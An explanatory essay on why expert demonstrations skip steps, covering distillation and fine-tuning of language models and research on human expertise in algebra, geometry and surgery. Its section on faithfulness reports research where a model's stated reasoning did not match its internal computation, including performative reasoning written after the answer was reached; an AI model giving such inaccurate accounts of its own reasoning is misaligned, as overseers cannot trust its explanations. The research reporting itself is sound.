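# Expert demonstrations that skip steps, and what learners who imitate them miss

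## How models learn from demonstrations, and three things a demonstration can leave out

A demonstration is a worked solution that a teacher gives a learner to imitate. The teacher may be a person or a computer program, and when the learner is a language model, the teacher is often a stronger language model. People who know a subject well tend to misjudge what beginners need in order to learn it (psychologists call this the expert blind spot), and their solutions often leave out steps that a beginner cannot supply. A weaker model that imitates such solutions may also be unable to supply the missing steps.

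An expert looks at the equation 2(x + 3) + 4 = 18 and writes "x = 4". A beginner needs to see the steps in between, 2(x + 3) = 14 and then x + 3 = 7. The expert's answer is right, but it leaves out three kinds of things.

The 14 and the 7 are compressed steps, intermediate results that the expert used, or could have used, but did not write down. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of mathematical training data, calls such a jump a "thought leap" and defines it as two neighbouring steps with too little between them to make the transition explicit and coherent. How much needs to be written down depends on the reader. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, gives an easy example in which a solution continues "Next, we add 42 to 16" when nothing earlier explains the 42. In a harder example, one group of annotators marked the statement that a part of something is present in that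 something as a necessary step, and another group did not.

Discarded search is work the expert did and then abandoned. Perhaps she began by expanding the bracket, got 2x + 6 + 4 = 18, saw that she now had more terms to collect, and went back. Expanding would have worked, but more slowly. On harder problems the abandoned approach often fails, and a reader of the clean solution never learns that it was tempting or how the expert recognized that it wouldn't work.

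A demonstration can also leave out the reasons for its steps. In solving 2(x + 3) + 4 = 18, the expert subtracts the 4 before dividing by 2 because the 4 was added last, so it comes off first. Dividing first is also valid, but then every term needs dividing, and a beginner who forgets this gets (x + 3) + 4 = 9 and x = 2. Writing out the 14 and the 7 doesn't explain the order of the steps or show the abandoned expansion.

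### How a model trains on a demonstration

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A sampling program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes between a question and its final answer.

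Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already trained on a great deal of text and trains it further on demonstrations. For each token of a demonstration, the training program looks up the probability p that the model gave to that token and charges a loss of minus the natural logarithm of p. The loss of the whole demonstration is the sum:

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question and yₜ is the t-th token of the demonstration. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one at 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one at 0.05 adds about 3.0. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the sum. Some versions divide the sum by the length of the demonstration, as *LARK* (2026) does. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) points out that the gradient for a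 token depends directly on the probability p that the model already gives it. The upward push on the demonstrated token's score is 1 − p, so the push is strongest for tokens the model considered unlikely.

Under this formula, the model always conditions on the demonstrator's earlier tokens rather than its own, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. The formula also scores only what the demonstrator wrote, so an unwritten step contributes nothing to it.

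Training on demonstrations from a stronger model is called distillation, with the stronger model as teacher and the weaker one as student. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) describe the usual recipe in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. The teacher writes a trace and an answer for each training question, the researchers keep only the examples with the right answer, and the student trains on those with the loss above. Most work uses the teacher's text alone, because the owners of commercial models seldom release the underlying probabilities. The filter checks only the final answer, so a bare "x = 4" would pass, and so would a trace that reaches 4 through a false step. Training runs may also cut off traces longer than 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, which can leave out more of the reasoning (*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*,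 2026).

A model can also improve without any demonstrations, if a program can check its answers. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A rule gave each attempt a reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, and it ignored what the reasoning said. Training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group, using an "advantage":

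A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in right attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer and began to include restarts. In one, the model squares an equation twice, breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait.", and starts over from the original equation. Such a trace includes the search that a textbook solution leaves out. DeepSeek later distilled smaller models from the finished system, so the traces that one model found by trial became demonstrations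 for others.

### What a jump does to the student

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of a compressed step. Suppose that each written line counts as a single unit, and that a student shown 2(x + 3) + 4 = 18 assigns a probability of 0.05 to the immediate answer "x = 4". Its loss on the expert's demonstration is then about 3.0. If the demonstration instead has all three lines, and the student assigns each a probability of 0.9 given the lines before it, the loss is about 0.1 per line, or 0.3 in total. The probability that the student writes the whole chain unaided is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

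So three likely steps can replace one unlikely one. But if each line has a probability of 0.9, a chain of thirty lines has a probability of about 0.04, which is lower than the jump's. Extra lines help only when they make the lines after them much easier.

Real models show gaps of this size. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) gave 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) grade-school word problems from GSM8K. In one condition, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer and stopped the model 16 tokens later, which left no room for working. Median accuracy was 25.9%, compared with 91.9% when the models could write out their steps. But a jump that defeats one model can be much easier for another. Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model tested with its built-in reasoning switched off,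 gained only 6.1 points from writing its steps on the same kind of problem, and 16.0 on harder competition problems.

Written steps help because a model computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations can build on one another within a pass. Once a token is written, the next pass can start from it. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that for some tasks no amount of training removes this limit. If the trace is replaced with text that does not depend on the trace's content, accuracy falls to whatever a fixed-depth computation can reach, which is chance on the hardest of these tasks. When they erased the traces of open models working on competition mathematics, accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. The theorem matters for demonstrations that compress a long calculation into a line, but not for a three-line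 equation, which should fit easily within one pass of a modern model.

Fine-tuning on the expert's answer raises the probability that the student outputs "x = 4" after this question. Several kinds of change to the parameters would lower the loss, and the demonstration doesn't specify which one to make.

The student may memorise the answer, in which case it gets this equation right but fails when the 18 becomes a 20. It may instead pick up a surface cue, such as that the answers to these exercises are usually small whole numbers, or that some fixed recipe for combining the four numbers works whenever the equation has this layout. Or it may learn to compute the 14 and the 7 internally, without writing them. This last outcome does happen. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal workings of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered a question about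 the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found an internal representation of Texas, which the question didn't mention, and when they swapped it for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

The outcome seems to depend heavily on the student's training data. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a small model from scratch to answer chains of additions and subtractions without writing out any intermediate results. When the lines of each problem always followed the order of the calculation, the model correctly answered every test problem of up to five steps. It also answered 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, though it had seen neither length in training. By altering the model's internal activations, the researchers found that it calculated the intermediate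 results internally, storing each at the end of its step and using it in the next.

They then shuffled the order of the lines in training, and accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%. The new model had learned a shortcut. In a problem such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, one can ignore the letters and keep a running total, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, to get the correct answer, 9. This fails when a letter follows the minus sign, as in b = 3 − a. On five-step problems, the model got about 90% right when no line had this form, between 9% and 20% when one line did, and 2% or 3% when four did. GPT-4o, a large commercial model from 2024, showed the same weakness when it had to answer three-step problems immediately, with accuracy dropping from nearly 100% to about 30%. These are toy problems with two operations, and stronger models will manage longer chains. Still, a model trained on demonstrations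 that skip steps can do well on familiar layouts without having learned those steps.

### True steps and used steps

Suppose the student does write out its steps. One can then ask whether the steps are right, and also whether the student used them.

Step correctness, which many papers call validity, is whether each written step is true and follows from what came before. Faithfulness is the degree to which a written trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a trace as faithful if the question influences the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful if the question influences the answer in a way that bypasses them. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes too.

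The equation shows that a trace can be faithful without being correct, and the reverse. A student might subtract 4 from 18, write 2(x + 3) = 13, and continue to x + 3 = 6.5 and x = 3.5. If someone corrects the 13 to 14 and the student now gets 4, it was relying on that line, so the original trace was faithful but wrong. Another student might have memorised "x = 4" and write the 14 and the 7 because its demonstrations had them. Every step in its trace is true, but the trace is unfaithful because the student would still answer 4 if someone replaced the 14 with a 20.

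Anthropic found something close to this second case. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, but internally it had run two calculations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Claude gave the explanation after the answer, so it is not quite a reasoning trace, and the researchers say their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives an example in which the trace came before the answer. A student model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer by step 1 but kept writing out reasoning steps.

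A right answer guarantees neither property. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models only on correct traces for synthetic word problems, where a program can check every step. On problems like those in training, right answers and correct steps nearly always occurred together. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the right answers came with a faulty trace. More than half of those traces had correct arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. The usual distillation filter, which checks the final answer, would keep all of these faulty traces. The researchers add that a faulty trace is not conclusive evidence about faithfulness, since the model may have done useful work that it did not write down.

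Researchers suggest four ways to improve demonstrations. Some would write in the missing steps, so that the student sees the 14 and the 7. Others would fit the demonstration to the learner, because some students need lines that others don't. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), for instance, the teacher repairs the student's own draft. A third group would show the expert's search, including the bracket that the expert expanded and then gave up on, so that the student also learns when to abandon an approach. A fourth would let the learner try the equation itself and have a teacher or a checking program score or correct its attempts.

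## Why human experts leave steps out, and how many

The reason the steps are missing partly determines which of these repairs makes sense. An expert who thinks of the 14 but doesn't bother to write it can easily add it. If she no longer thinks of it, she may not notice that it's missing. If she reached the answer another way, she may have to work out the line from scratch. Psychologists have some evidence for all three cases, mostly from people who talked aloud while they solved problems.

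### How practice merges steps

The best-known explanation comes from the psychologist John Anderson, whose *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1981) models a skill as a collection of rules of the form "IF this is the situation, THEN do that". The IF part of a rule has to match what the person has in working memory, the small store of things she can keep in mind at once. A beginner has no rules for the new subject, only facts, such as the wording of a theorem, and some general rules for following instructions. She must hold the facts in mind while she works out what to do with them, which is slow, and she often loses her place.

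Practice changes this in two ways. When two rules fire one after the other, the learner combines them into a single rule, which Anderson calls composition. In proceduralization, facts she used to look up become part of her rules. In Anderson's example, a telephone caller might start with one rule that dials the first digit and another that finds the next digit and dials it. Composition gives her a rule that dials both, though she still has to keep the number in mind. If she often calls Mary, at 432-2815, proceduralization puts the digits into the rule, until she has a single rule for the whole number: IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 432-2815. Anderson reports being able to dial some numbers without knowing them as facts.

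The general formula for composition is:

IF A THEN B, followed by IF C THEN D, becomes IF A and (C − B) THEN B and D

Here C − B stands for whatever the second rule requires that the first does not already supply. Take a child adding 614 and 438, who has a running total of 4 in the right-hand column and now comes to the 8. She has two rules:

- IF the goal is to add in a digit, THEN set the subgoal of adding that digit to the running total.
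- IF the goal is to add two digits, and you know their sum, THEN the result is that sum.

The first rule puts the subgoal "add 8 and 4" into the child's working memory. The second rule uses that subgoal and the fact that 8 and 4 make 12 to give 12. When the rules merge, the subgoal is no longer needed as a condition, because the first half supplies it, so C − B leaves only the fact about the sum. The formula would keep the subgoal among the actions, but Anderson's system deletes any subgoal that one half of a merged rule sets and the other half completes. The resulting rule is "IF the goal is to add in a digit, and you know the sum of that digit and the running total, THEN the result is that sum." The child now gets from seeing the 8 to having 12 without "add 8 and 4" passing through her working memory.

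An expert solving 2(x + 3) + 4 = 18 could skip the 14 in the same way. If she subtracts the 4 with one rule and divides by 2 with another, she needs to have 2(x + 3) = 14 in mind when she applies the second. A merged rule doesn't require this. Merging the rules can affect what she can tell a beginner, because a novice's deliberate steps leave a memory trace that the novice can inspect and describe, whereas automatic steps often don't, according to the research on thinking aloud summarised in Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali's *Expert Blind Spot* (2001).

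Anderson's evidence includes recordings of one student learning to use the side-angle-side rule, under which two triangles are congruent (the same shape and size) if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem that needed the rule, the student read its wording aloud more than once, paused repeatedly, and matched the sides and the angle one at a time. After four more problems, the student recognised "right off the top of my head" that the rule applied, without reciting it. But one student's remarks can't show that rules merged in the way the formula describes.

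If each neighbouring pair of rules merged whenever the solver used them, a chain of eight rules would shrink to four, then two, then one. Anderson expects working memory to stop the merging eventually, because the IF part of a merged rule keeps growing. He also describes tasks in which the old rules remain and compete with the new ones. An expert who still has the old rules should be able to return to small steps if she slows down, which would make missing steps fairly easy to recover.

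Merging steps can also make experts overlook simpler solutions. In experiments by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, which Anderson discusses, people solved a series of geometry problems by proving two triangles congruent. They then used the same method on a problem with a much simpler proof, in which the two angles were opposite each other where two lines crossed. A demonstration from someone who had fallen into this habit would be correct but longer than necessary.

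Practice can also remove steps without merging any rules. Delaney, Reder and colleagues point out in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement* that new strategies in mental arithmetic often have fewer intermediate steps because people recall what they used to work out.

### Experts who plan in patterns

Anderson himself helped produce some of the best evidence that merging is only part of the explanation. Koedinger and Anderson (1989), in *Perceptual Chunks in Geometry Problem Solving*, recorded five skilled people thinking aloud as they worked on geometry proofs: two mathematics graduate students, two psychology researchers with long experience of geometry, and a high-school geometry teacher. Four solved one problem each and the fifth solved eight, for 12 recordings in all.

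In one problem, a line runs from corner B of triangle ABC to a point D on the opposite side, AC. The angle ADB is a right angle, and BD cuts the angle at B in half. The task is to prove that D is the midpoint of AC. A full written proof has seven steps:

1. BD is perpendicular to AC.
2. So the two angles at D are equal.
3. The two angles at B are equal, because BD bisects the angle there.
4. BD is a side of both small triangles.
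5. So the two small triangles are congruent.
6. So AD and DC are equal.
7. So D is the midpoint.

One solver had a plan in 13 seconds. He read that the angle was right, remarked that the lines were "perpendicular on both sides", read that BD bisected the angle, and said "we're done". From his explanation afterwards, Koedinger and Anderson concluded that he had seen that the triangles were congruent. He had made the inferences in steps 1 and 5 and skipped the other five steps. He hadn't looked at what he was supposed to prove, but it hardly mattered which part the problem asked about, because all matching parts of congruent triangles are equal.

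According to Koedinger and Anderson, skilled solvers skip steps because they see a diagram as a few familiar figures, each with a cluster of facts attached. For two congruent triangles that share a side, the cluster holds five facts about matching sides and angles, and any of six pairs of these facts is enough to establish the rest. The solver already had two of the five (the equal angles at D and at B), so he got the other three at once. A computer model built on this idea correctly predicted whether solvers would mention or skip a step while planning in 80 of 97 cases. The solvers skipped more than half of the steps. The fit is good, but the researchers had based the model on verbal reports, and one person supplied eight of the 12 recordings. A test on new solvers would be more convincing.

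They doubted, for several reasons, that their solvers had simply merged the written steps. Composition merges whichever rules fire in sequence, so it doesn't predict the clear pattern in what the experts skipped. The solvers also couldn't always fill in the skipped steps straight away when writing out the proof. This would be odd if they had built their shortcuts from those steps, because they still used the small rules whenever they wrote a proof and had no reason to forget them. Composition would also create intermediate shortcuts that yield two, three or four of the facts in a cluster before creating one that yields all five, but the model matched the solvers without any of these. The solvers didn't seem to be planning loosely and ignoring details either, since that tends to produce some plans that fail, and theirs never did.

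Their fuller account, *Abstract planning and perceptual chunks* (1990), suggests that seeing a problem in terms of figures may also help explain why experts remember the state of a problem so well and can solve fairly simple problems by working forwards from what they know. This kind of explanation may fit geometry unusually well because geometry uses diagrams.

The dispute affects how to repair a demonstration that skips steps. If experts have merged the written steps, putting the lines back restores reasoning they once did. But if they plan through geometric figures, they never found the proof by working through its seven lines, and a beginner who studies all seven still won't learn why the solver looked for two triangles.

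An expert who sees the figures may also have hardly any dead ends to report, even where a beginner would meet a great many. For one of the harder problems, Koedinger and Anderson estimated that a systematic search through the written rules of geometry would pass through more than a million states before finding the shortest proof, while a search through the figures would pass through at most eight.

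### When solvers begin to skip

In 1996, Stephen Blessing and Anderson studied how people begin to skip steps, using an invented task so that nobody started as an expert. Blessing (1996) explains in *The Use of Prior Knowledge in Learning from Examples* that the task, Symbol Fun, is algebra written in arbitrary symbols, with some of the rules changed. The learner gets a string of symbols that corresponds to something like −x + A = B and rewrites it line by line until the symbol for x stands alone on the left.

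Blessing and Anderson distinguished two kinds of skipping based on what people said while they worked, as Blessing and Dronek (2006) describe in *The Effect of Einstellung on Compositional Processes*. In overt skipping, the solver stops writing a step down but still does it mentally. With more practice, she may begin covert skipping, where she no longer does the step at all. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) cite the same study for the finding that, with practice, people also stop consulting worked examples and mentioning them aloud.

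Blessing and Dronek then tested whether people begin to skip a step covertly once they stop writing its line. They had 26 undergraduates solve 96 problems each. Half had to leave out the middle line from the start, and the other half had to leave it out only after writing it for 48 problems. After every 24 problems, the students judged whether the second line followed from the first in 54 pairs of lines, half of which had a line missing in between. A student who has merged the two steps should judge a pair with a missing line about as fast as an ordinary one, and a student who still performs both steps should take longer.

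Among the students who had begun by writing the middle line, the extra time grew as the experiment went on. Blessing and Dronek take this to mean that these students never skipped steps covertly. They suggest that people who become fluent at separate steps may have too little to gain from merging them. The result was only just statistically significant by the usual threshold, and it comes from psychology students doing one artificial task. Still, it suggests that a writer who leaves steps off the page may have gone through every one of them mentally.

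Beginners skip steps too. *Developing Problem-Solving Expertise for Word Problems* reports on chemistry students who learned to calculate the concentration of a solution, for instance when 20 grams of sodium sulphate dissolve in enough water to make 500 millilitres. Of the students who only read worked solutions, 6 (43%) skipped the first two steps of the method, as did 8 (57%) of those who had no worked solution. Those who skipped them went directly to an equation that links mass and concentration, here 20/142 = M × 500/1000, which gives a concentration M of about 0.28. None of the students who learned from an interactive version skipped any steps. The groups were small, but some of these beginners were already writing solutions that another beginner might find hard to follow.

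Blessing's dissertation also shows that learners may form overly narrow rules from examples when they lack the knowledge behind them. In his computer model of Symbol Fun, a learner looks at how one line of an example changes into the next and guesses a rule. If the learner doesn't know which symbols are operators, the rule may be as crude as "if the line has 11 symbols, drop symbols 3 to 6", which fits that example but few others. Across four experiments with people, those who knew less about the syntax formed less general rules. A language model may similarly pick up a surface cue from a bare "x = 4".

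### How many steps surgeons leave out

Counting omissions requires a list of what the expert could have mentioned. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports such a list for cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. In 2010, researchers filmed three experts teaching the operation at the University of Southern California. They then interviewed the same experts using cognitive task analysis, a structured interview that draws out steps and decisions people leave out when they describe a task. They interviewed three more surgeons the same way and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps.

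While teaching, the experts left out, on average, about 28 of the 46 steps (60%). They omitted 10 of the 14 steps that consisted of clinical knowledge (71%), 14 of the 27 actions (51%) and between three and four of the five decisions (73%). They told the trainees how to carry out only 13% of the actions on the list.

When the experts first described the operation to an interviewer, without prompting, they covered 20 of the 46 steps, or 44%, which was little better than they had done with trainees. Prompting raised the figure to 31 steps, or 66%, but 15 were still missing. The experts could report the 11 extra steps when asked, as one would expect if their old, small rules had survived.

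The experts had not necessarily forgotten all 15. Surgeons operate differently, so a list drawn from several of them probably includes steps that only some perform. A surgeon who described everything she does would then still miss part of the list. In the teaching figures, some of the omissions may also be anatomy that the teacher expected her trainees to know. The researchers attribute the omissions to automatic knowledge and regard them as unintentional. That is plausible, particularly for the steps that surgeons recalled when prompted, but the counts alone don't show whether a surgeon failed to notice a step or judged it unnecessary.

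There were also only three experts, so one terse teacher could change the averages a lot. The figure for decisions is the least reliable because it rests on only five items. It may also be the most important, since a trainee who has watched the actions still has to know what to do when the next patient's neck looks different. These experts seem to have left out a large part of what their colleagues considered worth listing, but 71% and 51% are not safe estimates of what experts omit in general, let alone of what a learner needs.

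### What experts think beginners find hard

Even an expert who can recall a step has to judge whether a beginner needs it. In a 1999 paper on what she called the curse of expertise, Pamela Hinds examined how well experts predict novices' performance. According to a summary by the business-advice site Think Insights, the experts underestimated both how many errors novices would make and how much time they would need. An expert who thinks a task is quick and easy for a beginner will probably explain less of it, but a time estimate doesn't show which steps the expert would leave out.

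People can make this kind of misjudgement without merging any rules. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* reports four experiments in which participants studied trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know the answers. Participants' own knowledge distorted their estimates, even though trivia questions have no intermediate steps to merge. A demonstrator might therefore leave out a line she is aware of because it seems too obvious to write.

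Nathan and colleagues use the term "expert blind spot" more broadly. They say that people who know a subject well tend to organise teaching around its formal structure, and assume that learners will find the formal version easiest because it is compact. Their large-scale example is the New Math, an American reform that began in the 1950s, in which academic mathematicians rebuilt school courses on set theory and number theory. Nathan and colleagues argue that it failed because the designers arranged the material by the logic of the discipline, with little regard for how children learn it.

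The better evidence concerns algebra. Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, describe six versions of one problem. In the story version, a waiter named Ted multiplies his hourly wage by the 6 hours he worked, adds $66 in tips and finds that he has earned $81.90. What is his hourly wage? Another version puts the same question in words without the story ("starting with some number, if I multiply it by 6..."), and a third is the equation x · 6 + 66 = 81.90. The other three versions run the calculation in the opposite direction, so that the unknown comes at the end and arithmetic is enough. Two groups of high-school students, 76 in one year and 171 in the next, solved problems of all six types. The percentages they got right, with the first group's figure before the second's, were:

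| | Story | Words only | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown at the end (arithmetic) | 73 / 80 | 67 / 74 | 53 / 56 |
| Unknown at the start (algebra) | 59 / 60 | 54 / 48 | 37 / 29 |

Equations were the hardest format in every row. Given the story, the first group used a method that Nathan and Koedinger call unwinding in more than half of their attempts. The student takes the $66 from $81.90 to get $15.90, then divides by 6 to get $2.65, undoing the last operation first. The same reasoning explains why the expert removes the 4 before dividing in 2(x + 3) + 4 = 18. Unwinding and informal guessing succeeded about 70% of the time on the algebra problems, and manipulating symbols about half the time. The students left 30% of the algebra equations blank.

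Many teachers expected the reverse. Nathan and colleagues report a study in which 105 teachers ranked such problems by difficulty. The 39 high-school teachers ranked algebra stories hardest, reasoning that a student must first translate the story into an equation and then solve it. Their ranking did not correlate with the students' results. The 30 middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.73. For six types of problem, that is equivalent to putting 13 of the 15 pairs in the right order.

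The difference may be due to knowing more mathematics, but middle-school and high-school teachers also work with different students and different books. Some may have picked up the error from their textbooks, since Nathan and Koedinger found that the mistaken predictions closely matched the order of topics implied by common textbooks. Nathan and Petrosino's *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (2003) partly addresses this, because its 48 participants were still training to teach. Those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems, whatever programme they were on and whatever they planned to teach. They had presumably also spent longer with mathematics textbooks, so the two explanations remain hard to separate.

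Experts can avoid the error. Nathan and colleagues describe case studies of six English teachers who all knew literature well, three of whom had taken a teacher-education programme. When asked to choose books for an imagined class of 14- and 15-year-olds, the three who had taken the programme chose 78% of their books from fiction for adolescents, while the other three chose 72% of theirs from the literary canon. Six teachers are too few to settle much, but the comparison suggests that people can learn to judge what beginners need separately from learning the subject.

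These teachers could go wrong without leaving out a line. A high-school teacher could solve Ted's problem by writing x · 6 + 66 = 81.90, then x · 6 = 15.90, then x = 2.65. This solution skips no steps, but many of the students would still have done better starting from the story.

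## The view that missing steps should be written in

The simplest of the four proposals is to write in the missing steps. A learner may understand 2(x + 3) + 4 = 18 and be able to check that x = 4 fits, but not know how to get from one to the other. People who hold this view would add the lines 2(x + 3) = 14 and x + 3 = 7. They care little why the expert left these lines out, as long as someone can find the gap and fill it.

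Adding one missing line is sometimes enough to make a solution easy to follow. A problem from the 1989 AIME asks for the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1, which is tedious to work out by hand. But n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 equals (n² + 3n + 1)², and anyone who sees that line can put n = 28 and get 784 + 84 + 1 = 869. Small language models can also solve problems they had failed when they are given the opening part of a stronger model's trace, sometimes only a fifth of it.

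### Evidence from human learners

In 1985 the psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared two ways of learning to solve algebra equations. Some students only solved problems, while others alternated between solving problems and studying worked solutions. The students who studied worked solutions generally learned more, according to a summary by Reed, Corbett, Hoffman and colleagues (2013). Many later studies found the same result, which psychologists call the worked-example effect.

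The usual explanation is that an unaided beginner keeps comparing the equation with the goal and looking for a move that brings them closer together. This takes up most of her working memory, leaving little for noticing what kind of problem it is. In notes on the 1985 paper, the researcher Matuschak traces the idea partly to studies of chess players, which suggested that expertise depends on remembered patterns, and partly to findings that searching for a solution slows learning. Koedinger and Anderson's geometry solvers, who planned through familiar figures, fit this account well.

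Sweller and Cooper compared students who had worked solutions with students who had none. They didn't compare full solutions with solutions that skip steps, so their result can't show how many steps a solution should include. The advantage of having worked solutions also shrinks, and can reverse, as students learn more.

Research on cognitive task analysis, the structured interviews that drew extra steps out of the surgeons, addresses the question more directly. A 2013 meta-analysis pooled studies that compared training based on these interviews with training whose content was gathered in other ways. The average effect was a Hedges's g of 0.871. Hedges's g is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average trainee on an interview-based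 course would outscore about 81% of trainees on the other courses.

That is a large effect for a change in course content, but it comes from a fairly small number of studies and varied a lot with the type of interview and the setting. The interviews also bring out decisions and the reasons for them, which the surgeons had omitted even more often than actions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning when to do something, which extra lines of working wouldn't teach.

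### Why a gap can leave a learner with nothing to go on

There is also a mathematical argument for filling gaps. Suppose each example is a row of 30 random bits (zeros and ones), labeled "odd" or "even" according to the sum of 10 particular bits. The learner has to work out which 10, and there are 30,045,015 possible sets.

A learner that relies on correlations looks for a rule that predicts the label slightly better than chance and then improves it, but here it will find no such rule. A rule with nine of the ten bits right is correct 50% of the time, the same as a rule with none right. This is because the missing bit is 1 in half of the examples, whatever the other bits are, and flips the label whenever it is 1.

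If the demonstration gives running totals, the learner sees whether the sum is odd or even after two hidden bits, after three, and so on. The first total depends on two bits, so there are 435 pairs to try, and only the right pair matches the total more than half the time. Each later total adds one new bit to the previous total, so there are 28 candidates for the third bit, 27 for the fourth, and so on down to 21 for the last. That makes 631 candidates in all, instead of 30 million.

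The same arithmetic applies when only some of the steps are missing. If the demonstration shows only the total after five hidden bits and then the answer, the learner has 142,506 sets to consider for the first jump and 53,130 for the second. Halving the jump removes more than 99% of the search, but the learner still faces about 300 times as many candidates as when every total is written out.

Even without running totals, the examples contain enough information to work out which bits count. Each one gives an equation with 30 unknowns, where an unknown is 1 if that bit counts and 0 if it doesn't. Slightly more than 30 examples are usually enough to solve for all the unknowns by elimination, as in school algebra, keeping track only of odd and even. This method fails if some of the labels are wrong. With correct labels, the problem is easy for a program written to set up and solve the equations,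 but hard for learners that improve by small steps, as language models do in training.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved a much more general result in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. For a certain family of yes-or-no tasks, a simple neural network can reach any error rate above zero if the training examples include the intermediate results, and the number of training updates grows only polynomially with the size of the task. If the examples include only questions and answers, no polynomial-time learning algorithm does noticeably better than guessing.

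The negative half relies on standard but unproved assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory. It covers every efficient algorithm, so it needs harder tasks than the hidden-bits problem, which elimination solves efficiently. Wies and colleagues use the hidden-bits problem as a worked example for networks trained by gradient descent. In their version, half of the bits determine the answer, and the intermediate results are the parities (odd or even) of pairs, then of pairs of pairs, and so on.

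The positive half comes with several conditions. The network is an old-fashioned recurrent one, which reads its input one symbol at a time. It has to be very wide, and training changes only its internal weights, leaving the input and output weights at their random starting values. Each intermediate result must depend on only a few earlier items. During training the network always sees the correct earlier results, as in supervised fine-tuning. The number of updates, n, then has to exceed roughly

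((φ + log(1/δ)) / ε)²

where ε is the error rate one will accept, δ is the chance that training fails to reach it, and φ measures how complicated the individual steps are. Halving the acceptable error therefore takes about four times as much training. φ grows polynomially with the length of the text, but exponentially with the number of earlier items that a single step depends on. Deleting a written result makes the next one depend on more items, so in this formula the cost of a gap rises steeply with its size. The formula gives an amount of training that is enough, and a gap might cost less in practice.

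At test time the network has to continue from its own results, which may be wrong. Wies and colleagues prove that its error rate on the final answer is at most the sum of its error rates on individual steps in training. If each of nine steps goes wrong once in a thousand times, the answer is wrong at most 0.9% of the time. The bound is uninformative for thirty steps that each go wrong one time in ten, because the sum is 3 and an error rate can't exceed 1.

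Wies and colleagues extend the result to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, provided the examples show enough of the calculation. The proof doesn't cover the transformer networks behind today's language models, but experiments with transformers show similar gains. In one that they cite, a language model trained to add eight-digit numbers got more than 99% right when its training examples included the intermediate calculations, and about 35% when they didn't.

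Ordinary problems are usually easier to learn than hidden bits, because a half-right rule for arithmetic often beats chance and so gives the learner something to improve on. The small model that Lin and colleagues trained on ordered sums, for instance, worked out intermediate results it had never seen. *CoT Information*, by Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, offers a way to measure how much written steps add in a given case, based on how much better they let a learner tell competing hypotheses apart. For example, the line 2(x + 3) = 14 is what someone who subtracts the 4 from both sides would write, but it gives no support to the guess that answers are always small whole numbers.

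### What happens when researchers delete steps

Haolei Xu and colleagues tested the idea on language models in *Mind the Gap*. Their formal definition of a thought leap starts from an ideal solution with no missing steps and assumes a function V, which takes two neighbouring steps and returns "true" if the move between them is detailed enough and logically sound. A thought leap is a pair of neighbouring steps for which V returns "false", in a solution that still reaches its answer. The missing steps are the lines that, once added, make V return "true" for every pair.

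In one of their examples, the problem is to find how many times you must throw two eight-sided dice to be sure that some total comes up twice. The original solution gives the range of totals as 2 to 16 and the answer as 15 + 1 = 16. It leaves out that there are 16 − 2 + 1 = 15 possible totals, and that 16 throws can't all have different totals if only 15 exist. A reader could easily suppose that there are 14 possible totals.

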